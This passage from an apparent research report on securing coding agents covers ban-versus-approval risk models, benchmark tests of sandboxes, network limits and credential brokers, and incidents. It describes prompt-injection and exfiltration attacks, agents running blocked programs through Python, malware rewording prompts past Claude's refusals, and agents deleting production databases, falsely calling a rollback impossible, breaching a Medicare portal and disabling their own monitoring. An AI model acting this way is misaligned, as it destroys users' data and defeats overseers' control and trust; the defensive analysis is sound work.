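where *a* is the share of developers who would use protected agents with approval, *b* is the share who use unprotected agents under the ban, and *c* is the share who would use unprotected agents even with approval. The difference *b* − *c* is the unprotected use that the ban causes. If it is zero or negative, the ban can't do more harm in this model, however dangerous unprotected agents are.

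The threshold changes quickly with these shares:

| Unprotected use under the ban (*b*) | Unprotected use with approval (*c*) | Ban does more harm if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 20% | 5% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 15% | 16 |
| 10% | 5% | 16 |
| 5% | 5% | Never |

All of these numbers are illustrative. In every row, 80% of developers use protected agents with approval. The third row matters because Netskope's data show that many people keep a personal account after getting a company one. Approving an agent that developers dislike may do little to reduce unprotected use, while adding risks of its own.

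*r* also depends on how much people use an agent. If an unprotected agent is eight times as risky per hour but developers under a ban use it half as much, *r* is four. The model measures a leaked file and a deleted database on the same scale and leaves out the value of the work agents do. A company could reasonably accept somewhat more expected harm in return for that work.

Breach-cost data don't give a value for *r*. Canale and Soulis cite IBM's 2025 breach study, in which one in five organizations reported a breach involving unapproved AI. Organizations with high levels of unapproved AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so these figures can't show how much unapproved AI raises the chance of one. Organizations with a lot of unapproved AI may also have weaker security in other ways, which could explain some of the extra cost.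 The data cover all AI tools, not just coding agents, and don't compare banning tools with approving them.

Canale and Soulis also cite a model of "bring your own AI" policies in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline policies. Like the calculation above, the result depends on assumed values. It shows that a ban could achieve little, but not that any particular ban has.

### The case for a ban

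Bans are most likely to work where a company manages every machine that can reach its code. Application control can stop well-known agents from starting, network rules can block their providers, and source-code servers can reject logins from personal laptops. Homemade and short-lived agents are harder to find, but few employees will build one just to evade a rule. These controls reduce *b* in the calculation. If *b* falls to the level that would remain if the company approved an agent, the ban causes no extra unprotected use.

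A ban also makes more sense for people who gain little from an agent, such as someone who writes an occasional spreadsheet formula and can use a chatbot instead. The theory of the compliance budget predicts that few of these people will work around the ban, because they lose little by complying. Goldman Sachs's decision to restrict coding agents to its engineers fits this reasoning, although its traders and bankers had found uses for the tools.

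A temporary block can give a company time to review a new agent, write its settings and test them. In Italy, the regulator's ban lasted until OpenAI responded to its concerns, and the rise in VPN searches ended when the ban did. Companies can also use a short block after a security problem, such as the malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, while they check which machines are affected. A block with a published end date probably leads to fewer workarounds than an open-ended one, since developers can choose to wait.

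Even a short ban can reduce developers' output after it ends. Bonabi and colleagues found that in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, output among the newest GitHub users was still about 8.5% below its earlier level, relative to the comparison countries, though this estimate is less certain than the one for the ban itself. If a review keeps missing its deadline, a temporary block becomes permanent, and developers who were willing to wait may look for other tools.

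If a project contains secrets whose loss would be disastrous, a company may want to ban agents there even if a few people evade the ban, because preventing most use may matter more than protecting the remaining users well. The company can limit the ban to that project and provide an approved agent for everything else, which gives developers less reason to break the rule.

### A study that could settle the question

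A convincing test would compare similar teams, some under a ban and some with an approved, protected agent. A large employer that already bans agents could run this test as it lifts the ban, by randomly dividing its development teams into groups and giving another group access to the approved agent each month. The teams still under the ban would serve as the comparison, and random assignment would keep the most eager or careful teams from all going first.

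The researchers would have to measure unapproved use in both conditions. Endpoint detection could find many agents on company laptops, but not on personal ones. Surveys could cover those, although employees may not admit to breaking a ban. One solution is a list experiment, which estimates how many employees have broken the ban without asking any of them to confess individually. Half the employees see four harmless statements, such as "I work from home on Fridays", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have used an unapproved agent on company code". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% have used one.

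Harm is harder to measure fairly because approved agents leave logs. The company will notice more of their mistakes than those of unapproved agents, which could make the ban look safer than it is. The researchers should count signs of damage they can find without those logs, such as leaked credentials, restored backups and company code on public sites. Whoever investigates an incident should not know whether the team was under the ban.

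Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of developers cause one each year under one policy and 1.5% under the other, detecting the difference by conventional statistical standards would take about 7,700 developers in each group for a year, and more if incidents cluster within teams. Few companies employ that many developers, so researchers would need to pool data from several companies or also count near misses, such as a key that an agent exposed but nobody used.

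Even without counting incidents, the study would measure how much unprotected use the ban causes. A company could then put its own figures for *a*, *b* and *c* into the formula and would only have to estimate *r*. Goldman's restriction would be a poor substitute for the study, because its traders and engineers do different work and would probably have used agents differently under any policy.

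## What have tests of sandboxes, network limits and scoped credentials shown?

An approved agent is safer than an unapproved one only if its protections work. Several 2026 studies tested these protections by giving agents the same tasks with and without a limit. Network limits stopped nearly all the planted attacks that needed a connection to the attacker, but they also blocked legitimate work that needed the network. File limits worked completely in some agents and hardly at all in others. Scoped credentials have the least test evidence, although the reasoning behind them is strong.

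### SHarD, an agent with the controls built in

In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) asked whether a company could give its developers an agent with built-in security controls. The resulting system, SHarD (Secure Harness Distribution), is based on an open-source agent called Pi. One command installs Pi with an operating-system sandbox, a rule that blocks two deletion commands, and a scanner for skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions.

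Gore used one Mac to run 23 tests on Claude Code, Codex and Pi, with and without controls. Six tests covered the sandbox, six the skill scanner and two the deletion rule. The other nine covered "content protection", which included whether the agent obeyed instructions hidden in a document. A pass scored 1, a failure 0 and a mixed result 0.5.

| Agent | Without controls | With controls | With controls, adjusted |
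|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi (SHarD when controlled) | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

The adjusted score leaves out the nine content protection tests. Gore had tried a commercial filter for hidden instructions on Claude Code and Codex, but the filter reacted in only one of the nine tests and mistook the skill scanner for an attack. SHarD therefore has no such filter. SHarD's adjusted score of 100% means it passed all 14 tests of the controls it has. It scored 44.4% on the other nine.

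These tests are basic checks that a control works, so they can't show how much harm it prevents. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a file, and the test passes if the agent can't. Others check that permitted actions still work, such as fetching a page from an approved site. Gore did not measure whether the agents could still complete programming tasks, but did record delays. Skill tests took about two to eight minutes with the scanner and 18 to 30 seconds without it.

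Codex scored lower partly because the sandbox's network filter conflicted with Codex's own proxy, and Gore could not get the filter to run. The deletion rule did not improve Codex's score either. A company that tests a control on one agent therefore can't assume it will work on another.

The same model also gave inconsistent results. In one test, the user asks for a summary of a report that contains a hidden instruction. SHarD once found the skill scanner in its list of skills, then treated the request as a likely attack before opening the file. It passed without any control for hidden instructions, but never responded that way again in similar tests. A single observation gives no rate, but it shows why one pass is poor evidence of how a model will behave next time.

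In another test, Pi ran without controls and was asked to install a malicious MCP server. Pi does not support MCP servers, so it searched the disk, found Claude Code and installed the server there. Gore points out that a sandbox can prevent this by limiting which folders the agent can use.

### Six agents with each limit on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 2,500 trials of six agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, all using the model GLM-5.2. The 23 tasks resembled ordinary programming work, but the researchers had planted attacks in the material, usually presented as routine steps. For example, maintenance notes included an instruction to purge a job queue before applying a fix.

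Each agent attempted each task ten times per setting. Automated checks recorded how many of the attacker's goals and the user's requirements each run met. The table gives averages for the agents that the researchers could test in both settings.

| Limit | Attacker's goals met, off to on | User's requirements met, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% to 0.8% | 90.9% to 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% to 0.8% | 69.8% to 35.8% |
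| File path limits | 95.0% to 46.9% | 81.6% to 81.9% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% to 1.3% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% to 50.0% | 99.2% to 97.7% |
| MCP tool permissions | 82.2% to 54.2% | 73.3% to 73.9% |
| Project marked as untrusted | 75.3% to 40.3% | 100% to 80.0% |

The rows do not rank the limits, because the researchers tested each one on its own set of two to four tasks.

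In one network task, installing a required package also ran a script that sent data to the attacker. The network limit prevented the theft by blocking the package download. Of the 162 user requirements lost across the network tasks, 161 involved network access. Many companies would use a less strict policy than the one tested, allowing the package registry and blocking other addresses. That should let the package install while stopping the script from sending data out.

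Settings that sound alike can give very different protection, and the average for file path limits doesn't show this. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero in Codex, where the setting was its operating-system sandbox, and from 90% to zero in gptme, an open-source agent. It stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code.

Even with a list of allowed commands, agents could run an unapproved program through an approved one. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a checking program that wasn't on the list, so the agent ran it through Python, which was. In another run with the same settings, the agent finished the task without the program. Blocking dangerous commands sometimes improved the agents' work, because one attack copied a signing key into the report the user had asked for.

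The loss of useful work in the last row came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in untrusted projects. The other four agents still met every user requirement, while the attacker's success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

This is good evidence that technical limits can stop attacks after a model has accepted a planted instruction. It is weaker evidence about how many attacks these limits would stop in practice, because the researchers used only one model and wrote the attacks themselves. Newer Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test even in bypass mode, which would leave fewer for a sandbox to stop.

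Dhuri's network filter blocked every attempt to cross a boundary. Without the filter, agents crossed one in 4 of 60 runs, two with Codex and two with OpenCode. However, a script error gave the unfiltered runs a different instruction file from the filtered ones, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

### Secrets sent to an approved address

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested attacks that steal data through an approved destination. In one scenario, an agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and planted text tells it to include a secret. They ran 110 trials and then 300 on a larger set of tasks, all with one local model.

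A sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm the researchers measured. But agents completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, because they could not upload anything. When the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to the approved service, agents could upload again, but the theft also succeeded again.

Next, they added a check that refused any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets. Harmless work still succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending the secret's value without the name in front of it. In a 12-run follow-up, a stricter check accepted only uploads that exactly matched the expected text. It blocked both attacks but also refused two harmless uploads with different formatting. In four more runs, allowing for formatting differences fixed this problem.

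Anthropic describes a similar flaw in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. The agent's allowlist had to include Anthropic's address. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through that address. Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own login token.

### Scoped credentials and credential brokers

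In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt as part of an internal security exercise. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the colleague's Amazon cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic argues that only file and network limits would have prevented the theft, but the exercise did not compare results with and without those limits.

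Another approach is to keep the keys away from the agent. A credential broker is a program outside the agent's environment that holds the keys and adds them to approved requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) proposes one for a group of healthcare agents after an audit found keys in shell startup files, project `.env` files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent can still use the broker but can't copy the keys.

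*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) evaluates a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault, which gives the agent's code only the names of connections. Its tests look for keys in environment variables, 12 common file locations and cloud servers' internal credential services. They also send requests to sites that echo back what they receive, to check whether a key reaches the wrong host. The tests cover theft of the key but not its misuse. If the key permits deletion, an agent can still ask the broker to send a deletion request, so the company also has to limit what the key permits.

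Tests of privilege rules for tools are encouraging. Progent checks every tool call and its arguments against fixed rules. Singh and Srinivasa quote its developers' finding that on AgentDojo, a general test of agents that use tools, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while success on tasks without attacks fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. Those tests used GPT-4o and did not focus on coding agents, which often have a command shell that can do almost anything the user can.

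None of these studies replaced a developer's full-access database key with a read-only one and measured the resulting damage. They therefore don't show how often a company can restrict its credentials that tightly, or how often an agent finds another credential nearby with broader access.

### Fewer permission prompts

The makers of coding agents mostly measure interruptions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. In February, Cursor reported that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures are not comparable because they measure different things in different products. OpenAI says its sandbox reduces approval fatigue but gives no figure.

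Fewer prompts could improve safety if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither Anthropic's figure nor Cursor's measures this. Users also lose the chance to refuse actions that a sandbox permits.

### Which limits act on which harms

The table combines the test results with how each limit works.

| Limit | Overeager action | Prompt injection | Malicious package | Misuse of access the task needs |
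|---|---|---|---|---|
| File limits | Stop damage outside the permitted folders | Protect keys if they also block reading | Protect keys if they also block reading | No effect inside those folders |
| Network limits | Help only if the action needs a blocked address | Stop uploads to unlisted addresses | Stop a script from sending keys to unlisted addresses | No effect at approved addresses |
| Command rules | Stop the commands listed | Stop the commands listed, but not other routes | Can stop the installation, but not a script it starts | No effect on allowed commands |
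| Scoped credential | Refuses operations outside its scope | Refuses operations outside its scope | Refuses operations outside its scope | No effect within its scope |
| Credential broker | Little effect | Hides the key | Hides the key | No effect on requests it accepts |

The last column matters most for overeager actions, because they often use access that the agent needs for its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials with harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and some agents also delete `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. The file is in that folder, so a sandbox that lets the agent write there would allow the deletion. A backup would help more, because the user could restore the file.

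Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Asking probably reduced overeager actions, but the products also differ in other ways.

Stating in the prompt what the user had authorized also reduced overeager actions. On matched scenarios, Claude Code took such actions in 17.1% of runs without this statement and in none with it. Qu and colleagues see this mainly as a problem for test design, since a prompt that spells out the boundaries leaves the agent nothing to infer. The result also gives developers a reason to state the boundaries, although doing so does not enforce them.

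None of these limits replaces a contract with the model's provider, which still receives the company's code.

### Laptop, container or remote workspace

A company can also limit harm by moving the agent away from the developer's files and keys:

| Where the agent runs | What this removes from its reach | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, with a sandbox around commands | Blocked files and addresses, for shell commands only | Anything open to its file tools, MCP servers and hooks |
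| Container on the laptop | Files and programs outside the container | The project, shared folders, credentials inside and allowed addresses |
| Virtual machine on the laptop | The laptop's own system and unshared files | Shared folders and allowed addresses |
| Remote workspace run by the company | The laptop's files and stored keys | Whatever the company connects to the workspace |
| Vendor's cloud | The laptop's files and stored keys | The copied project and allowed addresses |

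Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session.

Claude Code's cloud sessions also keep the developer's real GitHub token outside the agent's environment. According to Anthropic, the agent receives a narrower credential, and a proxy checks each Git request before adding the real token. For example, the proxy can block pushes to any branch except the one set for the task. A malicious package in the session could still alter the code on that branch, so someone has to review the branch before merging it.

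Isolation can reduce what the security team sees. Claude Cowork's virtual machine appears to EDR on the laptop as one closed program. Anthropic lets administrators collect the agent's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that moves agents into virtual machines or remote workspaces needs monitoring there too.

Developers may also be able to run the agent somewhere less protected. Claude Code can itself enforce only one of these options, the sandbox around shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a shared container setup a convention, because developers can also run Claude Code outside it. To require the container, a company has to use device management or application control.

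None of these studies compares the rate of harm on laptops with the rate in remote workspaces. The choice between them depends mainly on what the task needs. Unattended work on unfamiliar code suits a remote workspace without production credentials, because the workspace holds little to steal or damage apart from the project. Work that needs a phone attached to the laptop or a service on the office network may have to stay on the laptop, with the whole agent inside a sandbox. If the company chooses a vendor's cloud, its contract with the vendor also has to cover the copy of the code stored there.

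### Why a company's results may be worse

Every trial in the attack tests contains an attack, but few real sessions do. If 10 of every 100,000 sessions met an attack like those in the network tasks, and the average results applied to whole sessions, network isolation would cut successful attacks from about six to nearly none. It would also interrupt every session that needed a blocked address. Developers would notice the interruptions every day but would almost never notice a prevented attack, so they would have good reason to ask for exceptions.

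An exception to a sandbox can be reasonable by itself, as with the extra writable folders and narrow command rules that OpenAI suggests for Codex. But a test of the original sandbox does not cover a command that an exception allows to run outside it. After a year, a company could have dozens of exceptions and no record of why it needed some of them.

Temporary permissions cause a similar problem when they outlast their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and briefly needs access to a second. The paper's system, PORTICO, removes such access when it is no longer needed. In tests on real code repositories, it left fewer outdated permissions available. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes measuring the problem directly by checking whether an agent can still use a permission after its legitimate use has ended. A company could apply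 the same check to its own exceptions, or give each one an end date.

Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code skips a managed settings file that the developer's account lacks permission to read, and starts without that policy. The only sign is a line in the output of its status and diagnostic commands. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may silently fall back to weaker protection inside a container that lacks the system features the sandbox needs.

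Dhuri's test program accidentally put four vendors' access keys in every agent's environment, and one OpenCode run printed all four. No agent used another vendor's key, but a company laptop can easily hold more than four keys.

Software projects rarely set their own limits on coding agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files in code repositories (0.5%), compared with 33.4% of the files that define automated build jobs. Companies may set limits centrally, so the figure does not measure how many agents run without limits.

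Published results can help a company choose its limits, but it has to test its own setup each time after it grants an exception or the agent is updated. Gore's simple checks work well for this. An administrator can place a fake key on a developer's laptop and have the agent try to read it, send it to a company test server outside the allowlist, and write to a forbidden folder. The administrator should repeat the checks through an allowed interpreter such as Python.

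## What do real incidents show about which controls were missing and which held?

In the best-documented incidents, agents usually did damage through access nobody meant them to use, such as a token left in a file. Written instructions did not stop them. Backups stored elsewhere and limits on which folders an agent could open worked better. Few accounts describe the security software on the machines involved, so these cases provide more evidence about credentials and backups than about device management or endpoint detection.

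### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The fullest account is founder Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. A single request deleted the production volume in nine seconds and made the volume's own backups unavailable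 to PocketOS.

Crane says PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions both warned against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its action.

PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the missing data.

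Railway recovered the data soon afterwards. Abdelwahab describes the recovery from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reported it. Railway keeps offsite backups for disasters such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Its web dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but requests sent directly to its API took effect at once. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers the API too.

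Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab pointed to the agent's misjudgement and the token's broad access, but admitted that Railway had not made it obvious which type of token to choose. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane. These explanations are compatible. The agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested, PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Railway let one request delete a live database without delay. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

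### Seven controls tested against the deletion

Crane does not say which endpoint controls PocketOS had. But Crane and Railway both published the agent's request, so readers can work out what each control could have done.

Mobile device management (MDM) alone would not have stopped the request, because the agent used `curl`, which the list of approved programs on a developer's machine would normally include. MDM could have helped indirectly by delivering a sandbox or stricter agent settings.

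Endpoint detection would have recorded that Cursor started `curl` and contacted Railway, but one encrypted request to a company's own hosting provider doesn't look like an attack. A rule about credential theft might have matched when the agent opened the token file, but such rules often depend on lists of known sensitive files, and this file may not have been listed. The deletion happened on Railway's servers, which a sensor on the developer's machine doesn't monitor. The endpoint record would mainly have helped PocketOS reconstruct the event.

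A permission prompt would have given the developer a chance to refuse. Crane complains that Railway asked for no confirmation, but does not say whether Cursor did. The command contained the word `volumeDelete`, which a careful reader would probably have questioned. But it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a developer could have assumed that the volume belonged to staging. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw. An automatic reviewer might have done better, since the user had not asked the agent to delete anything.

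If the token was stored outside the project folder, a sandbox that blocked reading outside that folder could have kept the agent from getting it. A sandbox that restricted only writing would have made no difference.

An egress allowlist would have blocked the request if Railway's API was not on it. But a team that hosts its staging system at Railway would probably have allowed the API, and the allowlist could not then have distinguished the deletion from other requests to that API.

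Once the request left the machine, only Railway could refuse it, and it would have had a reason to if the token's scope had been narrower. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, because Railway offers tokens limited to one project and one environment. A token for staging alone could not have deleted the production volume. But PocketOS needed this token to manage its domains, and if those belonged to the production system, the token needed access to production. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, points out that even Railway's narrowest token can do anything within its environment, so a token used to change domain settings in production could also delete production data. PocketOS needed a token limited to specific operations, which Railway did not offer.

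Railway recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. This would not help a company that still had an old token in a file.

A separate backup made most of the loss temporary, though it could not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could not use the backups stored with the volume when it needed them, and its only usable backup was three months out of date. Even a perfect offsite copy takes time to restore, which is why the rental companies still had problems that Saturday. Railway's 48-hour delay is better suited to this kind of mistake, because the customer can undo the deletion without waiting for a recovery.

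### Instructions in place of limits

A similar deletion happened nine months earlier on Replit, a platform where people build software with an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent deleted the production database anyway, then wrote that it had violated explicit instructions. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had write access to the live data.

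The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on data that still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it removes the agent's access to live data during development. A planning mode protects users only while they have it on. Since Replit's agent runs on Replit's own platform, controls on Lemkin's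 laptop would have made little difference.

The dispute over fault is sharper at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) summarizes a news report of at least two outages linked to AWS's internal coding agents. In one, an agent reportedly chose to delete and recreate part of a production environment, and a cost-analysis service was down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. The summary leaves out what permissions the agent had and whether anyone approved the deletion, so it isn't enough to determine fault. In any case, an agent that can delete a production environment has enough access to cause an outage, whoever granted that access.

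Newer cases show how much depends on backups:

- In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.
- Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. The show could not air, which suggests that no complete copy was available.
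- SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a different mistake. Junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another, so a deletion in a permitted folder can reach files outside it. A sandbox that checks where a file is really stored could stop this, while a rule that checks only the written path might not.

The evidence for these three is thinner than for PocketOS or Replit, where both the customer and the platform gave public accounts.

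### Malware that used its victims' agents

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a set of build tools that developers install about six million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that the attacker had stolen Nx's publishing token through a flaw in its automated build process. The packages stayed available for four hours. During installation, a script searched the developer's machine for secrets, tried to get local AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI to find more, and uploaded the results to public pages on GitHub.

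The security company Wiz later examined data from more than a thousand victims. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed, and that about half of all victims had at least one AI command-line tool installed. The malware started these tools with their permission prompts turned off, but they still failed in most cases:

- Almost a quarter of the requests to Claude ended in a refusal. Refusals depended partly on wording, which the attacker kept changing during the attack.
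- Gemini CLI's default limit to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
- Some tools had expired credentials, no remaining credit or a faulty configuration. Claude Code sometimes stopped because the user had never accepted bypass mode.
- Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

The AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files taken this way, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole attack. Ordinary code in the package did most of the damage by taking tokens directly. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* argues that attackers could have done the whole job with prewritten code, which would have been easier to test. Banning bypass mode or confining an agent to its project would therefore have reduced the loss only slightly.

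The Gemini result is still unusual evidence because a default limit held during a real attack rather than a test. It does not measure how well the limit works against an attacker who expects it.

Network limits would probably have done little to stop the theft, because the stolen data went to GitHub, which most developers need. The script created new public repositories in the victims' accounts. A GitHub token without permission to create repositories would have blocked that step, though the malware would still have gathered the secrets on the machine.

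The Nx Console extension for VS Code also helped spread the attack by automatically installing malicious versions of Nx, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. A company that allowed only approved extensions could easily have approved this one, since it came from Nx. Nx removed the automatic installation the next day.

Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations it had identified as victims, and the vast majority did not know the attack had affected them. This suggests that their endpoint detection either missed the theft or raised alerts that nobody connected to it. Much of the evidence was in developers' personal GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover. Wiz found these companies through leaked data, so its sample excludes any whose controls stopped the upload.

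The stolen tokens stayed useful for days. More than 24 hours after GitHub took down the pages with the leaked secrets, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked. The attacker used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. GitHub then revoked most of the tokens, leaving about 5% valid. Tokens that expired after an hour would have limited this second stage, regardless of what happened on the laptops.

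At one company, an intruder used a developer's stolen GitHub token to reach the source code and then get temporary cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*. A cloud role with too many permissions let the intruder create administrator access, copy data and destroy production resources. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says this took less than 72 hours. A role with fewer permissions could have contained the intrusion even after the laptop and the token were lost.

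Nx noticed the attack because the malicious versions lacked a signature showing where they were built, but the package registry still let people install them. Nx then stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. These measures did not prevent another compromise, this time of the Nx Console extension itself, for which Nx published a postmortem in May 2026.

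### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

An agent can also harm people outside the organization that runs it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI's research team had an internal agent look into public spending on medicines. A coding agent with open web access could do something similar, although this incident did not involve a coding task on an employee's laptop.

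Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a public portal for Medicare statistics and found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without a password. It then read some non-public files and created a small test file.

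The damage was limited mainly because the portal's server held totals on health spending, while patients' records were kept separately. That separation protected the records more than any control known to have applied to the agent. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept its access.

Both sides were slow to detect the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs, but did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. Live monitoring might have caught the intrusion, but only if someone had defined what the agent should not do on other people's servers.

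An egress allowlist is hard to use for open-ended research because nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need. A search tool limited to a stored index, like the one OpenAI uses for its staff's Codex, would have kept the agent from contacting the portal, but the agent also couldn't have used it to find data missing from the index.

Both the agent and the portal were at fault here, too. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the data was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", but that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and ordered an urgent review. OpenAI announced a new framework for investigating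 and disclosing such cases.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent should not be able to change its own controls. On a company laptop, it should run without administrator rights, be unable to edit its managed settings, and send its logs to a system it cannot alter.

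### Counts across companies

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, tried to look beyond individual cases. They collected 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, news reports and online forums. A Claude model helped sort them, and researchers then reviewed the results. They were left with 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an attacker. They classified the incidents as follows:

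| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Missing access limits, or an agent going beyond them | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Fabricated or silently corrupted results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

The counts add up to 218, which matches neither total, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. The collection also includes incidents that did not involve coding agents, such as stranded robotaxis and a retailer's chatbot records left in an exposed database. At least one account is out of date. It says PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had announced a full recovery weeks earlier.

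Halamish and Tokarev write that coding agents working without confirmation steps caused the overwhelming majority of the deletions, which fits the accounts from Replit and PocketOS. But Halamish and Tokarev do not count how many of the 65 cases involved a sandbox, a scoped credential or a working backup, so their data can show which kinds of harm reach the public but not which controls reduce them.

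Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. The news site Claw Times reports on a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Token Security published in April 2026. In it, 65% of organizations said that AI agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident in the past year. The most common consequence was data exposure, at 61%, followed by disrupted operations, at 43%. The Claw Times report does not compare organizations with and without particular controls.

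That 65% is hard to reconcile with Intezer's alert data, in which an organization's own agent caused none of the roughly 15 confirmed attacks. The two sources probably measure different things. A survey respondent can call a brief data exposure an incident, while Intezer counted only confirmed attacks as compromises and classified agents' risky actions separately.

### Why published incidents can mislead

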